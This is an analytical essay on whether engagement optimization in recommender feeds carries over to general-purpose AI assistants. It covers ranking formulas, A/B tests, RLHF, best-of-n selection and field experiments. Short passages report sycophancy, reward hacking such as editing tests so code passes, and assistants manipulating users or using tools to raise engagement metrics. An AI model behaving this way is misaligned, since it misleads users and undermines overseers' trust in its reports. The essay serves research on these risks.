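# Where the Recommender Precedent Fails for General-Purpose AI Assistants

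## What the recommender precedent says and how assistants differ

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items from a catalogue, such as videos, posts or products, for each user. Examples include Facebook's feed, the YouTube homepage and TikTok's "For You" page. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model product that answers open requests in text and may use tools to act, for instance by running code or sending an email. Companies improve both kinds of product in much the same way. They change something, measure what people do, and keep the change if their chosen metric goes up.

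That resemblance is why recommenders come up so often in arguments about AI. In an early essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon wrote that thousands of engineers and a sizeable share of the world's computing power were devoted to increasing metrics such as clicks and time spent, which only loosely track what users care about. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) apply the lesson to assistants. They argue that platforms learned that clicks were a poor guide to users' longer-term interests and turned to "long-term value", but then mostly measured it as retention or sustained engagement. Assistant training relies on ratings and comparisons of single answers, which they think risks a similar mistake.

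### How a recommender works

A large platform has far too many items to examine closely each time someone opens the app, so the system narrows them in stages. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed the common design from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation filters remove items in forbidden categories. Candidate retrieval, a quick and rough step, then cuts what can be millions of remaining items to about 500 that might interest the user. X (formerly Twitter) has a larger candidate pool. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put it at about 1,700 posts per visit in the code X released in 2025. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest from models that match posts to the user's interests.

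A trained model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each candidate. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, defines the estimate as ŷ = f(v, H, E), where v is the item, H the record of the user's past behaviour and E the current context. The formula has no term for what the user would ask for if given the chance. Platforms usually predict several actions at once. In the notes to its May code release, X (2026) lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post, and blocking or reporting its author. The model that makes these predictions is a transformer, which X adapted from the language model Grok-1. Chatbots use the same type of neural network, so the type of network no longer distinguishes a feed from an assistant.

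A weighted sum turns the predictions into one score per item:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Blocks and reports carry negative weights. The choice of weights strongly affects the ranking. According to a 2023 blog post that Bekavac and Mayer cite, Twitter's documentation at the time gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. Suppose one post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, and another has a 2% chance of a like and a 0.4% chance of a reply. With equal weights, the first post ranks higher. With Twitter's weights, the first scores 0.077 and the second scores 0.128, so the second ranks higher even though fewer people would like it. The system then sorts the candidates by score, adjusts the order to keep one author or topic from filling the screen, and shows the top of the list.

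### The two loops that tune it

Platforms tune this machinery in two loops. In the first, they train the model on logged behaviour. People click on some things in a feed and scroll past others, and their reactions become the next batch of training data. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes this as a closed feedback loop, because the feed has already influenced the behaviour the model learns from. Thorburn and colleagues point out, as popular accounts tend not to, that this training rewards the model for predicting clicks accurately and doesn't directly reward it for causing more of them. The push toward more engagement comes from ranking items by predicted engagement, and from the second loop.

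That other loop is the A/B test, a live experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares a metric. An engineer proposes new weights or a new model, some users receive the change, and the company ships it if the metric improves and no other tracked metric gets much worse. X's code supports such tests. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in it, all with a default of zero, because X sets the real values while the system runs and can vary them between experiment groups. Outsiders can therefore see which actions X predicts but not which ones it rewards.

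Both loops run faster than they used to. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that writes suggested searches for the homepage of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. Its engineers retrain it every day by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on clicks. In a ten-day A/B test, the daily updates raised click rates. In a thirty-day test of the whole system, orders attributed to it rose 10.31% and the share of users who came back within a week rose 3.73%. Proposing variants, once a job for experts, is becoming automatic too. *A/B Agent* (2026) compares tuning strategies from a language-model agent with strategies from human experts, in live tests with one core metric and several "guardrail" metrics that must not get worse.

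### The precedent as an argument

Laid out in steps, the precedent runs as follows.

1. A company wants something it cannot measure quickly, such as satisfied users or revenue years from now, and picks a number that it can measure, such as clicks or watch time.
2. Its engineers and its training runs produce many variants of the system.
3. The company keeps the variants that raise the number and drops the others.
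4. The comparison registers that the number rose. It carries no information about how.
5. If some variants raise the number by a route nobody planned, the company keeps those as well, and after enough rounds the system behaves as if it sought the number by whatever routes were open.
6. Companies tune assistants in this way too, so assistants will come to behave as if they sought engagement or approval.

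Facebook provided a clear example of step 3 in early 2021. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Arvind Narayanan recounts how the company surveyed users and trained a model to recognise posts that were "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people also opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. Comparing versions by app visits was enough to produce this result, even if nobody at the company preferred bad posts.

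The result in step 5 is emergent optimization, which is behaviour that arises from repeated selection on a metric and raises that metric by routes nobody designed. The definition doesn't imply that the system intends anything, and an investigator can check it by observation. The behaviour must raise the metric, which the investigator can test by comparing versions with and without it. It must come from the selection, so it should grow as selection continues and fade or change form when the company selects on something else. Finally, the designers must not have put it there on purpose, which code and internal documents can sometimes establish. The behaviour doesn't have to be harmful, so a feed that learned to show people excellent cooking videos by some unplanned route would qualify.

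Real cases rarely pass all of these checks cleanly. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by a score it called "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of showing more from friends and family. The formula gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, and posts that provoked outrage reached more people. This was the opposite of the plan, so Facebook is unlikely to have intended it. In 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The cut might have shown whether the reshare weight was the cause, but comments kept a high weight and divisive posts attract comments. Narayanan concludes that nobody outside the company can tell whether the cut helped.

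The line between designed and emergent behaviour is even harder to draw for assistants. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) lists human-like cues and a warm tone among the deliberate design choices, while sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest) may emerge from training. One participant in that study complained that every chat ends with a series of questions. The transcript would look the same whether a product team had asked for those questions or training had favoured them because they kept people typing.

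Stuart Russell gives a stronger version of the precedent in *Human Compatible*, where he says that the way to maximize clicks is to change users so that they become more predictable. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes the passage. The six steps do not depend on this stronger claim.

### How an assistant is made

An assistant begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words and word fragments. The pretrained network can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company does next to make a version of ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tunes the network to imitate ideal responses written by people or earlier models.

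Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers to a prompt, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback the scores go back to people's preferences: raters compare candidate responses and say which they prefer, as *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) explains. Since raters cannot read every answer that training produces, developers usually fit a reward model, a second network that predicts the preference. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give the standard formula. For a conversation x with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the reward model r minimizes

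loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the other's. A reward model does roughly the job that an engagement predictor does in a feed, since each is a learned stand-in for a human reaction. The feed uses its predictor to choose among posts that already exist. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model to alter the network that writes the answers.

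Other rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. Nie and colleagues regard these verifiable rewards as a main reason useful assistants have advanced faster than sociable ones. OpenAI combines many signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and says their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. These weights are closely analogous to those in a feed's scoring formula.

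Before launch, OpenAI runs standard tests and safety checks, has experienced staff try the model, and then gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test that tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. User reactions can influence a model at two points, as a reward during training or as a measure that helps decide whether a finished candidate ships. Nie and colleagues used them at both points for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict, among other things, whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, used the predictions to help select training examples, and evaluated each public release in a seven-day A/B test. They went through fifteen versions. Those characters are designed for social chat, so the case shows that both uses are possible with a language model, but not how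 heavily anyone relies on them for a general assistant.

### Five claimed differences

Each of five differences could weaken or strengthen the inference from feeds to assistants. The most visible is the action space, the set of outputs a system can choose from. A recommender must recommend items from its catalogue, and Xu and colleagues treat suggesting a nonexistent item as an error to eliminate. An assistant writes its own sentences and, with tools, takes actions outside the conversation.

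Assistants also differ from recommenders in how they make money. According to a second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, platforms tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because they can sell that attention to advertisers. A subscriber to an assistant pays the same monthly fee however much they use it, and every answer uses computing power that the company pays for.

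Another difference is that assistants learn much more than feeds do from explicit feedback, which is judgements that people deliberately give. Feeds learn mostly from implicit feedback, which is inferred from behaviour. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because they had orders of magnitude more completed views.

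The source of the content also differs. Anyone can post to a social network, and people who make videos for a living study what ranks well and make more of it. An assistant's developer trains the model that produces the output, so the metric affects what the user reads directly rather than through outside creators.

The last claimed difference is in the strength of the evidence for harm. Critics of assistants can cite documented failures of particular models, whereas Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their essay in October 2021 conceding that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was weak and speculative. If recommenders did little harm, the precedent is a weaker reason to worry about assistants.

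None of these differences is clear-cut. In *What's the Difference Between Search and Recommendation?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) placed dozens of ranking products on scales such as explicit to implicit signals and open to closed inventories, and found products all along them. Taobao's search suggestions already fall between a feed and an assistant, because a model writes them and is then trained on users' clicks.

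### Four questions for each difference

A company selects more strongly on a metric when it chooses among more versions. If the variants' effects on the metric follow a bell curve and tests measure them without error, picking the better of two gains on average 0.56 standard deviations, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of a thousand 3.24. Repeated rounds can add to the gain. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the year after its launch, which is little selection compared with a feed, but reinforcement learning inside each update compares a great many answers. Using the metric in the launch decision instead of in training would weaken the selection considerably.

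Selection can keep only behaviours that some variant of the system shows, so it is limited to what the system can do. A feed can put an angry post first but cannot write one, and a text-only assistant can flatter its user but cannot delete a file.

Selection on a metric, however strong, does no harm unless a behaviour can raise the metric without serving the user. Narayanan's example of such a gap is the web advertisement with a picture of earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that one click in a thousand, out of morbid curiosity, counts as success, and the system has no record of everyone else's disgust. He thinks optimization for clicks, which advertisers learned to exploit, almost certainly produced these pictures without anyone intending to disgust the public. Checkable tasks have gaps too. A program can pass its tests and still not work, which is a case of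 reward hacking, or scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

Facebook took about two years to cut the reshare weight, whereas OpenAI started to withdraw a sycophantic ChatGPT update on 28 April 2025, four days after it began the rollout. But how quickly a company notices and undoes a fault depends on the fault. Facebook found that extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, a decline that a test of a week or two would have missed. Narayanan argues that no A/B test can detect harm to a whole society, because the harm reaches the control group too.

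Eight kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and they have different strengths. Researchers can use theory to work out what a perfect optimizer would do with a given metric and action space, but real training may never produce that behaviour. Laboratory training comes closest to testing cause, because researchers choose the reward and can watch a behaviour appear as selection goes on, but the users are often simulated. Field experiments on feeds change the ranking for randomly chosen people and measure the effects on them, usually over weeks or months. Live tests of chat products have real users and real metrics, but the company decides which results to publish.

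Incidents prove that a fault got past the checks a company had in place, but the cause stays uncertain because several changes usually shipped together. User trials can reduce some of that uncertainty by measuring how people rate and respond to a flattering model. Business records are evidence of how strong the selection is, because they show which metrics a company has reason to raise, but they cannot show what its model does. Measurements of content supply, such as what creators post before and after a ranking change, can separate the algorithm's effect on a feed from the creators' effect.

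## What theory predicts: choosing from a catalogue versus generating text

Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm built to maximize clicks gets more of them by making users more predictable, because it can then keep showing them items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

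For a recommender to learn to change users in ways that bring more clicks, the items it shows must affect users, and some of the resulting states must yield more clicks than others. Training must be able to detect which items lead to those higher-click states, and it must credit an item with the clicks that come after it. The period over which it gives this credit is called the horizon. A system trained only to predict the next click has a horizon of one step, so extra clicks from a changed user tomorrow don't affect which item it chooses today.

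### The objection and the replies

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubted that any existing one did. zdgroff argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be too small to distinguish from noise and small next to the gain from showing people what they already want. zdgroff also distinguished new preferences from new information. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel and comes back for the next video clicks more without wanting anything different.

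A commenter called reallyeli suggested a simpler explanation, that feeds show extreme content because people click on it and the system maximizes clicks. Users may well become more radical and click on more of it, but the explanation works even if that change has no benefit for the algorithm. Another commenter, nora, replied that the pressure Russell describes is strong if preferences are malleable and algorithms are powerful enough to detect that malleability, and that both conditions probably hold.

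Part of the disagreement was over the word "intentionally". SamClarke pointed out that training keeps whichever model does best on its objective, so if changing people's preferences helps, it hardly matters whether the model does so intentionally. reallyeli agreed to drop the word and asked instead whether, if extreme content did not make people more predictable, training would have selected a model that showed less of it. reallyeli guessed not, since extreme content gets clicks immediately.

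### A two-step example

reallyeli also proposed an experiment, in which an algorithm chooses between an item that is likely to get a click and one that is less likely to get a click but polarizes the people who do click. Here is a version with numbers, in which the system makes two recommendations to the same user and the provocative item changes everyone who sees it.

| First item shown | Chance of a click now | Chance of a click next time | Expected clicks |
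|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Provocative | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

One-step training picks the safe item because 0.5 is more than 0.4, while training on the total picks the provocative one. An A/B test that counts clicks over a week also favors the provocative item, even if engineers trained every version one step at a time. If one version happens to show the provocative item more often, its users click more, and the company keeps that version.

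The provocative item loses 0.1 of a click now and gains 0.4 later if it changes the user. If it does so with probability p, showing it increases total expected clicks when 0.4p is more than 0.1, so it must work more than one time in four. Real posts are probably far less persuasive than that, which supports zdgroff's doubt. But the threshold falls as the horizon grows. If the change lasts for the next ten recommendations, the threshold is one in forty, and for a hundred it is one in four hundred.

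reallyeli's rival explanation fits the same table with one number changed. Give the provocative item a 0.6 chance of an immediate click, and one-step training picks it too. The user still changes and still clicks more afterwards, so an outside observer would see much the same feed in both cases. To tell them apart, one has to ask what training would choose if users never changed. The 0.4 item would then lose to the safe item, and the 0.6 item would still win.

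### How an outer loop lengthens the horizon

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) support the point about A/B tests with experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "present" when a behaviour would improve a learner's performance, and "hidden" when the learner would not acquire the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. In the example above, the gain from the provocative item is present but hidden from a one-step learner. They tested whether a second round of selection, outside the learner, would reveal such a hidden incentive.

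One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past self. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the reward on the next step by a full point. A learner trained only on the immediate reward should therefore defect, and with ordinary training, learners almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly varies their learning rates. Large populations often came to cooperate, giving up immediate reward for more reward later. The rewards had not changed, and each learner still trained only on the immediate reward.

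A company that trains several versions of a feed on the next click and keeps the one with the best results does something similar. The analogy is loose, because the effect was stronger with more learners and more frequent replacement, and few companies copy and replace whole models that often.

More surprisingly, some populations cooperated even when the outer loop measured only one step. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its current reward includes the benefit of its own past behaviour. One-step Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, also led to cooperation in three of five runs, without any outer loop. Shortening the measurement period in live tests may therefore not help. If a version of a feed keeps the same users for a month, a comparison of clicks on the last day still includes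 the effects of whatever that version did to them earlier.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners among copies of the environment so that a different learner collects the benefit of each investment. A platform could do something similar by reassigning users to different versions every session. Swapping brought cooperation down to near the ordinary level in most of the simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news feed.

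That news feed is the closest of their experiments to Russell's case. With the outer loop, recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Only recommenders with more than 60% accuracy showed the effect. Less accurate ones changed users less than recommenders trained without the outer loop did. But the researchers built the influence into the simulation. Seeing an article in the top position always raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. The experiment shows that selection can exploit such influence, but it doesn't show whether real readers are so easy to influence.

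### What long-horizon training does to simulated users

Outer loops matter less if the system already trains on long-run reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) analyses this case with a causal diagram. A recommendation can affect a user's opinions, which the system never observes directly. Those opinions affect later clicks, which are the reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its reward along this path. The system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something it would not have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect opinions. This definition formalises the question that reallyeli asked on the forum.

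In the simulation, a recommender shows each of five users thirty political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other post. Posts from the opposing side make users more partisan, so they become more likely to click their own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%.

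This time the recommender was trained by Q-learning with credit for later clicks, and it learned a strategy with three phases. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked. Then it switched to left-wing posts, by which point the user had moved further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on the centrist user, whose clicks it had no way to increase.

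The result depends heavily on the assumption that opposing views polarize people, which Kasirzadeh and Evans took from research on social media users and greatly simplified. They also chose a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy in a problem this small, so the simulation shows what an ideal optimizer would do but is little evidence of whether a commercial system would learn that policy.

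Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the polarizing strategy with a crude alternative that shows random posts for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The alternative earned about as much reward. They find this alarming, because training kept settling on the polarizing strategy when a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. The result is also partly reassuring, because a company that compared the two in an A/B test would have had little reason to prefer the polarizing one.

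*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger gap. The researchers represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Their simulated users drift toward preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, an idea adapted from economics. In two regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, so a feed that moves them there gets more engagement. The simulation therefore has Russell's mechanism built in, and the researchers say they chose this set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on it.

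The long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a one-step recommender. When the same choices were scored by users' initial preferences, the long-horizon recommender got −0.08 and the one-step recommender 1.99. Long-horizon training raised engagement by leading users to things they had not wanted at the start.

The one-step recommender also pushed users toward the same region, though less strongly. This complicates the objection to Russell because, although one-step training does not reward a system for changing people, the system can still change them as a by-product of what it shows.

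Carroll and colleagues' remedy is to predict how users' preferences will change before deploying a recommender. They trained a model on logged choices to forecast preference shifts under a new recommender, then penalized shifts away from users' starting preferences and from the preferences they would develop under a random feed. The penalized long-horizon system scored 6.21 by users' starting preferences, but its engagement fell to 5.28, so a company that selected on engagement alone would reject it. The learned forecasts also overestimated the unpenalized system's score by starting preferences, predicting 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08, although they still ranked the systems in the right order. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence real recommenders have.

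### Horizons in real systems

Some real recommenders have been trained to optimize for more than the next click. Flodorner, a commenter in the forum exchange, pointed to Facebook's experiments with reinforcement learning for notifications, but could not tell whether a one-step method would have done as well. YouTube's system is better documented. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a part of it that chose among millions of videos and was trained with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. The reward covered the 4 to 10 hours after each choice.

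That is long enough to favour a video that leads into a series, but far too short to capture the rewards of changing someone's politics. The system was also just one of many that nominated candidates, and a separate model did the final ranking. However, the live tests ran for several days and measured total watch time, so the outer loop had a longer horizon than the training. The tests could also detect small effects. One found a statistically significant increase of 0.07%, which weakens the argument that small gains from influencing people would always be undetectable.

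Long horizons are still not standard. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) write that companies still typically optimize for immediate signals such as clicks. They blame sparse feedback, uncertainty about what to reward, infrastructure demands, and the difficulty of evaluating a policy before launch. Even in newer recommenders that generate item codes, they say, reinforcement learning mostly trains the system to match an existing ranking model. Their own music recommender uses a discount factor of 0.9, so each later track counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. In the two-step example, the provocative item wins with any discount factor above 0.25, so a modest horizon would be enough to favor such items if listeners were as easy to change as the example assumes.

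Assistants start out closer to the one-step case, since their reward models usually score one answer at a time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens if a developer keeps such a model fixed and trains on longer interactions. The fixed model reflects people's tastes at the time they gave their ratings, so the assistant gains nothing by changing those tastes and may instead keep them from changing. In the paper's example, a therapy chatbot's user, Charlie, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial judgements would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

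Training on later satisfaction has the opposite problem. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health leaves her more satisfied than nagging her, so it helps her order fast food, and she ends up content. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a shorter horizon is a useful but imperfect way to limit such influence, because it removes some incentives to influence users but can create others.

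Optimization over a long horizon in a general-purpose assistant is therefore more likely to come from outside the model's training, when a developer compares finished versions by how much people use them. OpenAI's launch tests already track usage patterns. This selection is weak because each launch has only a handful of candidates, but Krueger and colleagues' evidence suggests that it can work without the model itself planning ahead.

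### Writing the provocative item

In the two-step example, a ranker can choose the provocative item only if somebody has made it. If nothing in the catalogue has the right effect, the ranker's best possible total is 1.0, whereas a text generator can write the missing item.

The difference between choosing and generating may be small for a site with millions of videos, because it already has something provocative on almost any subject. It matters more when the item has to be about the user. No catalogue contains a post telling a particular woman that she was right in last night's argument with her sister, but an assistant can write one in seconds. A feed also either shows a post or leaves it out, whereas training can make a model's answers more flattering a little at a time.

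The number of possible outputs is a poor measure of this advantage. A feed that fills ten places from 1,000 candidates has 1,000 × 999 × … × 991 possible pages, or about 10³⁰. An assistant that writes 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments has 100,000³⁰⁰ possible texts, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰. But a feed that ranked all 1,000 candidates would have about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orderings, far more than the assistant has texts, and would be no better at manipulating people. Most of those orderings differ only in places that users never scroll to, and nearly all of the assistant's possible texts are gibberish.

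Neither a recommender nor a language model searches its whole space of possible outputs. Chen and colleagues assumed that a user interacts with at most one video on a page and that a video's value does not depend on the others shown, so they could score videos one by one instead of scoring every possible page. A language model avoids scoring every possible response by choosing one token at a time.

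### How far selection can move a model

How far selection moves a model from where it began matters more. In the simplest case, best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, expressed in nats. It is the average, over the answers the new system gives, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one.

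The size of the change is easy to work out. Rank the model's answers by score on a scale u from 0 to 1, so that a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. The best of n answers then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper limit. The true figure can be much lower when a model has few distinct answers. With only two equally likely answers, the change never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

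The formula doesn't include the length of the text or the size of the vocabulary. Picking the best of n samples can make any particular answer at most n times as likely. Suppose a manipulative answer scores highest but the model writes it only once in a million attempts. With n = 4, users see it at most four times in a million. Models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery. If flattering answers score highest and the model already flatters 5% of the time, best-of-4 raises that to about 19%, and best-of-20 to 64%. Selection therefore spreads common habits faster than rare ones, however many texts are possible.

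Training can repeat selection, so it can change a model more than a single round would. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta fine-tuned its language model Llama 2 on the model's own best-of-n answers. If a model learned to reproduce the results of best-of-4 perfectly and the process were repeated, two rounds would equal best-of-16 and ten rounds would equal best-of-1,048,576. The one-in-a-million answer would then appear about 65% of the time. Real training copies less perfectly, but the same compounding can make a rare behaviour common without any single large step.

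Reinforcement learning can also move further from the original model than sampling can. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning that may drift by at most Δ nats, setting n = e^Δ. A training run with a limit of 10 nats would be compared with choosing the best of about 22,000 answers.

Developers hold this drift back by subtracting a penalty from the reward. In the form Beirami and colleagues give, training maximizes

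average reward − β × KL(new model, base model)

and the ideal solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If a flattering answer scores one point more than a plain one and β is 0.5, the odds of flattery rise about sevenfold. With β at 0.2, they rise about 150-fold. So the penalty is a real restraint, but its strength is a setting that the developer chooses. If the developer also measures drift from the previous release instead of the original base model, the multipliers compound from one release to the next.

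The penalty also measures change in the model's text, not in the person reading it. A small shift in wording could have a large effect on someone who talks to an assistant every day. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method penalizes the effect on the user directly, but it needs a model of how that user's preferences change, which is harder to build for open conversation than for clicks on a feed.

### What tools add

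A feed or a text-only assistant can raise its metric only by showing people something that affects what they do next, but an assistant with tools can also raise it by taking actions. For example, an assistant with access to a calendar could schedule a weekly check-in, and the reminders would bring the user back without persuading them of anything. If a test counted active days, a version that did this more often would score higher, whether or not users wanted the reminders.

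Tools can also let an assistant change how its reward is measured. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish tampering with a user from tampering with a reward function. A feed's reward is a fixed rule for counting clicks, which no recommendation can change. But a coding assistant that is rewarded when a program passes its tests may be able to edit the tests. Experiments are needed to find out whether models learn such strategies in training, and Williams and colleagues have run some with language models on simulated users and tool tasks.

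Counting outputs is especially misleading for agents. An agent with twenty commands has fewer choices at each step than a model choosing its next word, yet one of those commands may send money or delete a database. The effects can also outlast the version that caused them. Even if a company withdraws a faulty model within days, it cannot recall the emails the model has already sent.

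## What field experiments show about recommenders and their harms

In the simulations, researchers decided in advance how easily a feed could change its users. Field experiments give real people different feeds and measure the effects. Arguments about the results often treat three claims as one: that ranking raises engagement, that ranking changes what people see, and that what people see changes their attitudes or wellbeing. Each claim needs its own evidence. A feed might hold people's attention longer just by showing better cooking videos, and it might show them angrier political posts without changing their opinions.

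### Ranking and engagement

The largest test took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, randomly gave some participants a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left others on the usual ranked one. More than 20,000 consenting users took part on each platform for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that the chronological feed substantially reduced activity and time spent, with time falling by about 21% on Facebook and 11% on Instagram.

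X let users choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so researchers could run a similar test without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active US users in the summer of 2023 to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks, and 4,965 finished. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a user from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Among those already on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one lowered the index by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. In Twitter's own A/B tests, ranking also increased the time people spent on the site, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification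 of divisive content on social media*.

It is less certain that hostile posts in particular raise engagement. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile posts down or up in people's X feeds. In the first version of the paper, they found no significant effect on visits, likes or reposts, although the differences ran in the expected direction. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports the later result that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. If that result holds, a company that tests feeds by engagement has a small incentive to keep them hostile.

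Each of these experiments changed the feed for a few people and left everyone else's unchanged. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a simulation in which a whole network has chronological feeds. Retweets fell by 1.5 per user on average, but they rose in about a third of the months. The evidence that ranking raises engagement is therefore strong for an individual user but weaker for a whole platform.

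### Ranking and what people see

Several hundred participants on X installed an extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in the ranked feed and in the chronological feed. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often and posts from entertainment accounts 22% more often. Conservative posts appeared about 20% more often in the ranked feed, and liberal posts 3% more often.

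Nobody outside the company can tell whether anyone intended the conservative tilt. Gauthier and colleagues say effects like these depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, in this case Elon Musk. But they also cite earlier research that found a right-wing tilt in Twitter's ranking years before Musk bought the company. So the tilt may have come from ranking by engagement, or from different causes at different times.

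Ranking changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram in ways that didn't clearly support either side. Guess and colleagues found that the ranked feeds contained less political content and less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feeds. But Facebook's ranked feed also contained more uncivil posts, and less content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

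Meta made 63 "break-glass" changes during the experiment, which complicate the result on untrustworthy content. These temporary emergency measures, meant to limit election misinformation, altered the ranked feed that served as the comparison group, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) examined a separate set of Facebook data and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% in a period that began on election day and overlapped with the second half of the experiment. David Lazer, a co-author of the 2020 studies, told Northeastern University's news site that the emergency measures "had pretty dramatic effects".

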